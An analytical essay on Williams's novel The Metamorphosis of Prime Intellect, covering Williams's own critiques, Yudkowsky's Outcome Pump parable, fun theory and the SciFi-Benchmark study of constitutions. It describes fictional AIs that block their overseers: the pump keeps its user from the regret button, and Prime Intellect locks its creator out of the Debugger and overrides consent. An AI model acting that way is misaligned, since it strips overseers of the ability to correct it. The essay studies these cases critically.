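Lawrence's last request also has a strange result. He asks for endless pleasure and gets hunger, hard work and a companion who knows how to survive. Within about a week he is falling in love and more content than he had thought possible. Caroline tells him she is happy because, for now, she has no choices to make. Neither of them would have wished for this life in Cyberspace, where they could have asked for a copy of the Earth and left it whenever they liked.

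The two readings differ most on what happened to everyone else. If the Earth is real, trillions of people are probably gone, and Lawrence has reason to sob that he "killed them all". If it is a simulation, they may all still be alive, but Prime Intellect never told him and let him grieve until he died.

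## What readers have taken the story to show about AI

Alongside the web edition, Williams published two essays that criticise how Lawrence built Prime Intellect. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams calls the machine under-engineered, mainly because the Three Laws do not separate short-term goals, which belong to one job, from "supergoals", his term for the reasons for doing any job at all.

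Suppose someone asks for a ladder because she wants to mend her roof and keep her family dry. An assistant that shared the aim of keeping them dry might tell her that the ladder is too short, or suggest a better way to stop the leak. Prime Intellect would just supply the ladder. The criticism fits the Second Law, which turns each request into a goal. It fits the First Law less well, because preventing harm already works as a supergoal, and it led Prime Intellect to rewrite the universe. Adding ultimate goals would have helped only if Lawrence had chosen better ones.

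Lawrence's design left room for a sturdier ethical system, so Williams holds him responsible for leaving it out. Williams adds, however, that Lawrence does not seem to have much of an ethical system himself.

*Technical Background* complicates this verdict. Williams explains there that in the 1970s and early 1980s, nearly everyone expected a clever programmer to create AI by writing and debugging a mind. By the time he put the novel online, he no longer believed this. He expected that real thinking machines would need an education resembling a human childhood, and that their makers would find methods that work more by discovery than by design. In that case, a machine would have to develop its ethics through its education because nobody could install them as a finished part, and its makers might not know exactly what ethics it had learned.

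Williams writes that a mechanical dog can do without a well-planned ethical system, but that the lack becomes worrying when a similar system drives a car. He expected real machines to make mistakes, because their knowledge and control would have limits that Prime Intellect's seem not to have. In his short story *Passages in the Void*, the machines are as friendly as anyone could ask for, but they make an error that lets humanity die out. He therefore wanted a powerful machine's ethics to include rules for managing risk. Lawrence's formula has no such rules. A ratio of 0.999 compels Prime Intellect to act, however unsure it is of the figures used to calculate that ratio.

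### Who cites the novel

Few people who work on AI have written more than a sentence or two about the novel. An early exception is Marc Donner, who reviewed it in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2004 under the title "Deus est machina". He found the book creative and well written but flawed, and ranked it among the more important works of fiction about the technological singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people transform the world.

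A 2005 review on the Hokstad website instead reads the novel as a story about escaping reality into a simulated world, and groups it with the *Matrix* films and Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars*. *Review of Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2014) contrasts Williams with the novelist Greg Egan, whose immortal characters invent societies that have a purpose without death. In Williams's book, according to the review, life beyond the human condition is cold and meaningless, and AI is flawed however advanced it becomes.

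That describes the novel's mood fairly well, but not its author's opinions. Williams says that he likes technology and does not want to join Lawrence and Caroline on their empty Earth. He did not really agree with the story's gloomy point about people and machines when he wrote it, which is one reason he never tried very hard to publish it. He still thinks the point deserves an answer, though he admits he does not have one.

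Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, includes the novel in a list of recommended books on his website. A reader who found it through that list calls Prime Intellect "a kind of benevolent paperclip maximizer" in Educating Silicon's *My AI Reading List* (2025). The phrase refers to a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people.

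The comparison to a paperclip maximizer works for the alien worlds, which Prime Intellect overwrites because they have no value under its rules. It works less well for the machine's motives, because a maximizer always has a reason to make one more paperclip, while Prime Intellect seldom has to act under the First Law once the Change is complete.

*Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about the different disasters people fear from AI, mentions Prime Intellect only in passing, while discussing *Friendship Is Optimal*. In that story, by a writer known as Iceman, a superintelligence called CelestAI moves people into a simulated world of cartoon ponies. The essay describes it as nominally a horror story whose main effect is to make readers want pony heaven, or want to merge with Prime Intellect. That is an odd effect for a cautionary tale, but a reader who is afraid of dying may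 well envy Caroline after finishing Williams's first chapter.

### The Outcome Pump

The closest parallel to the novel in writing about AI is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a short parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so the user sees only the futures that aren't reset. If the device resets time after 99 percent of heads but only 1 percent of tails, the user sees a fair coin land on tails 99 times in 100.

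The user's elderly mother is inside a burning building. The pump cannot process English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls the mother's body into the air.

For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that an explosion is a thousand times less likely than a rescue by firefighters, but throws the woman so far that this outcome is ten thousand times as likely to survive the reset. The explosion is then ten times as likely as the rescue to be the final outcome. The user could forbid explosions, but in the next version the woman falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each repair records one more of the user's judgements, and there are far too many possible futures to list every judgement.

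Lawrence's hurried edits with the Debugger are repairs of the same kind, and cover only the dangers he thinks of at the time. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", but he makes an exception for genies that are neither very powerful nor very intelligent. Prime Intellect was such a genie until it learned to move matter.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Its makers attached an enormous penalty to pressing the button so that the pump would avoid upsetting anybody. But the pump can also avoid the penalty by stopping the user from reaching the button, and a burning beam falls on the user before they can press it. The lock-out in the novel follows the same logic, since Prime Intellect treats Lawrence's safeguard, the Debugger, as a danger to the people in its care.

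In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the parable because people were citing it as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He calls that a misreading. The pump is not an AI, and his point is about how much information it takes to specify what people value. That matters for what someone would have to make an AI want, because an AI could predict human judgements perfectly and still not care about them.

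The novel supports this distinction only in part. Prime Intellect would have made Caroline young again even if it had known for certain that, at 106, she would rather die, because it treats a death as worse than a breach of consent. But its ideas of "harm" and "human being" keep changing, and those changes can alter what it tries to do. This is how Caroline can talk it into reversing the Change.

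### Is Prime Intellect overliteral?

The paperback's blurb describes Prime Intellect as "taking the Three Laws of Robotics literally". That description fits parts of the story, such as the loophole that lets people wirehead and the cries for help that end a player's ordeal too soon.

Elsewhere Prime Intellect interprets its instructions freely. A literal machine would have kept its original physical test for who counts as human, and would not have inferred from one sniper that there might be another. It also would not have lost an argument about what its instructions were for.

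Making Prime Intellect less literal would have improved how it granted wishes. If it had asked AnneMarie what she hoped to get from endless pleasure, it might have found her something better. But it would still have restarted Caroline's heart and abolished ageing, since a generous reading of "do not let a human being come to harm" supports both at least as well as a strict one.

The larger fault lies in the values Lawrence gave the machine. He ranked survival above everything else and specified almost nothing about what people might want to survive for, so "overprotective" would describe the machine that carried out the Change better than "overliteral".

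Williams blames the lock-out, but that better explains why the trouble lasts for six centuries than why it starts. Lawrence opposed the Change, so he might have stopped it with a working Debugger, but everyone would then have depended on the judgement of a man whose ethics Williams doubts.

### Happiness and growth

Williams's second objection to Cyberspace would apply even to a machine with much better values. He argues that happiness is a state but life is a process. People enjoy solving a Rubik's Cube because finishing it changes them, and the pleasure fades once they have mastered something. He saw this among card counters in casinos, who found their first million an adventure but their second "just a grind". Some were so practised that they could barely hide their boredom while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour.

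Williams makes a similar point about tools. Someone who cuts a spear, kills a deer with it and eats the deer can see what the work was for. Because the spear will eventually break, there will always be another to make. Modern technology, by contrast, aims at finished things. Williams calls Prime Intellect "the ultimate endgame project", a crane that puts up all the buildings and never breaks down.

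One remedy would be to rewire people to be satisfied with a changeless life, but Williams thinks this comes close to wireheading. Another would be for people to keep growing forever, but he expects them to run out of room unless they also shrink from time to time, perhaps by forgetting.

The novel's figures allow a rough check of Williams's conclusion. Its universe has space for about 7 × 10^67 bits per person. If a mind began at 10^17 bits, an invented figure, and doubled every century, it would fill its share after 169 doublings, or about 17,000 years. If it instead added 10^17 bits each century, the space would last for 7 × 10^50 centuries. Williams's conclusion therefore holds if growth compounds, but people might be content to grow by a fixed amount each century.

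Yudkowsky starts from much the same worry in his essays on fun theory, his name for the study of what would make a life worth living once technology has solved the obvious problems. In *High Challenge* (2008), he imagines a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games. But good games take effort, so people ask for programs to help them play, and the trend ends with a player staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

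He would have machines take away low-quality work "to make way for high-quality work", and he would judge a life by its whole course rather than by the state it reaches. He does not conclude that people need inescapable hardship. LessWrong's summary page, *Fun Theory*, adds that a fulfilled life needs many different things, including love, learning and challenge. On this view, Cyberspace fails because Prime Intellect looks after only survival and wishes, and a better-designed machine might succeed.

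One reader of *High Challenge* objected that memories are physical, so a person's present state already contains the past and there is no need to count the journey separately. But memories can be false. A woman with implanted memories of building a canoe could be in exactly the same state as Caroline after her voyage without having built one. Anyone who thinks Caroline has something the other woman lacks must care about the course of a life as well as its present state.

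Williams and Yudkowsky still disagree about whether difficulty that people choose can replace difficulty they can't avoid. Caroline's 186 days in the canoe suggest that it can, since she could have stayed at home. Williams points instead to the empty Earth, where another day of life is worth working for because nobody can be sure of having it. The players who commented on Yudkowsky's essay also disagreed. One, who was wealthy and fit, had happily spent more than a thousand hours in the online game *World of Warcraft*, while another gave it up when progress "started to lose its shine". Both had ordinary lives to go back to, so their experience is weak evidence about six centuries of chosen difficulty.

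### What a novel can be evidence for

*Untold AI* (2018), a Sci-fi Interfaces series comparing films about AI with researchers' published warnings, says that stories may inspire researchers, "but they are not science". Williams's novel is a good example. He concedes that its account of how AI develops is unrealistic and says he needed it for the plot, including the transition to the last chapter, so the system crashes when Caroline wins her argument partly because he wanted an ending.

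Novelists also favour disasters. Educating Silicon lists more dystopian stories than utopian ones and attributes this to utopias being boring to write about. The number of novels that contain a catastrophe therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of one.

A story can show what follows from a rule. The shutdown of the alien worlds follows from Lawrence's formula by arithmetic that any reader can check. The novel is useful because it states the rule precisely enough for readers to work out cases the author left out, though it can't show that anyone will build a machine with such a rule.

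### Models that learn from text

Williams's guess about education came closer to current AI than his novel did, where a programmer enters severities into a register. Today's language models learn from huge amounts of text, and developers then train them further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. Some developers also write a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language, and have a model use it to criticise and revise its own answers.

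Iceman has withdrawn *Friendship Is Optimal* as a forecast, arguing, according to *Varieties of Doom*, that language models work nothing like CelestAI because they learn human values from text and do not pursue a fixed numerical goal. The essay calls the retraction premature. Yudkowsky's 2024 note suggests one reason for caution, since a model can learn from text what people value without adopting those values.

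In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) examined how models handle fictional dilemmas. They had a language model recall decisions made by robots and AIs in 824 works, including Williams's novel, and write alternatives to each decision. This produced 9,056 questions. People then marked which choices they would want a machine to make, giving a test set of 264 answers to 51 questions.

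The fictional machines did what people wanted in 21.2 percent of cases. A language model without a constitution agreed with people 79.4 percent of the time, and adding a constitution drawn from the stories raised this to 95.8 percent, or all but about 11 of 264 answers. So models from early 2025 could usually recognise a choice that people would reject, at least when it appeared on a list.

However, Sermanet and colleagues kept only the answers on which people agreed, which excludes the kind of choice that makes Prime Intellect interesting. Most people would want it to restart a patient's heart, but they would probably disagree about whether it should abolish death without asking. The models also only had to judge proposed actions. Prime Intellect does its worst damage with a plan that nobody else had thought of, and a test that supplies the answers cannot show whether a model would come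 up with such a plan.

The researchers had the same difficulty with short rules as Lawrence when they generated the constitutions. They found that many of the rules lacked nuance for awkward cases, so they had a model look for problems, write amendments and check new rules against those already on the list. For one constitution of 128 rules, the model rejected 1,446 candidates because they overlapped with others and 579 because they raised ethical problems. Some rules kept the violence of their sources. One, taken from Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.*, would let a robot attack people in immediate self-defence, which Asimov's First Law forbids.

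When the researchers added hostile instructions to the prompt, the model's agreement with people fell to 23.3 percent without a constitution but stayed at 92.3 percent with one. That result is more relevant to Lawrence's fear of military misuse than to the disaster he caused. Unlike his Laws, which are embedded deep in Prime Intellect, these constitutions are plain text in a prompt, so whoever controls the prompt can correct a bad rule or delete a good one in seconds.
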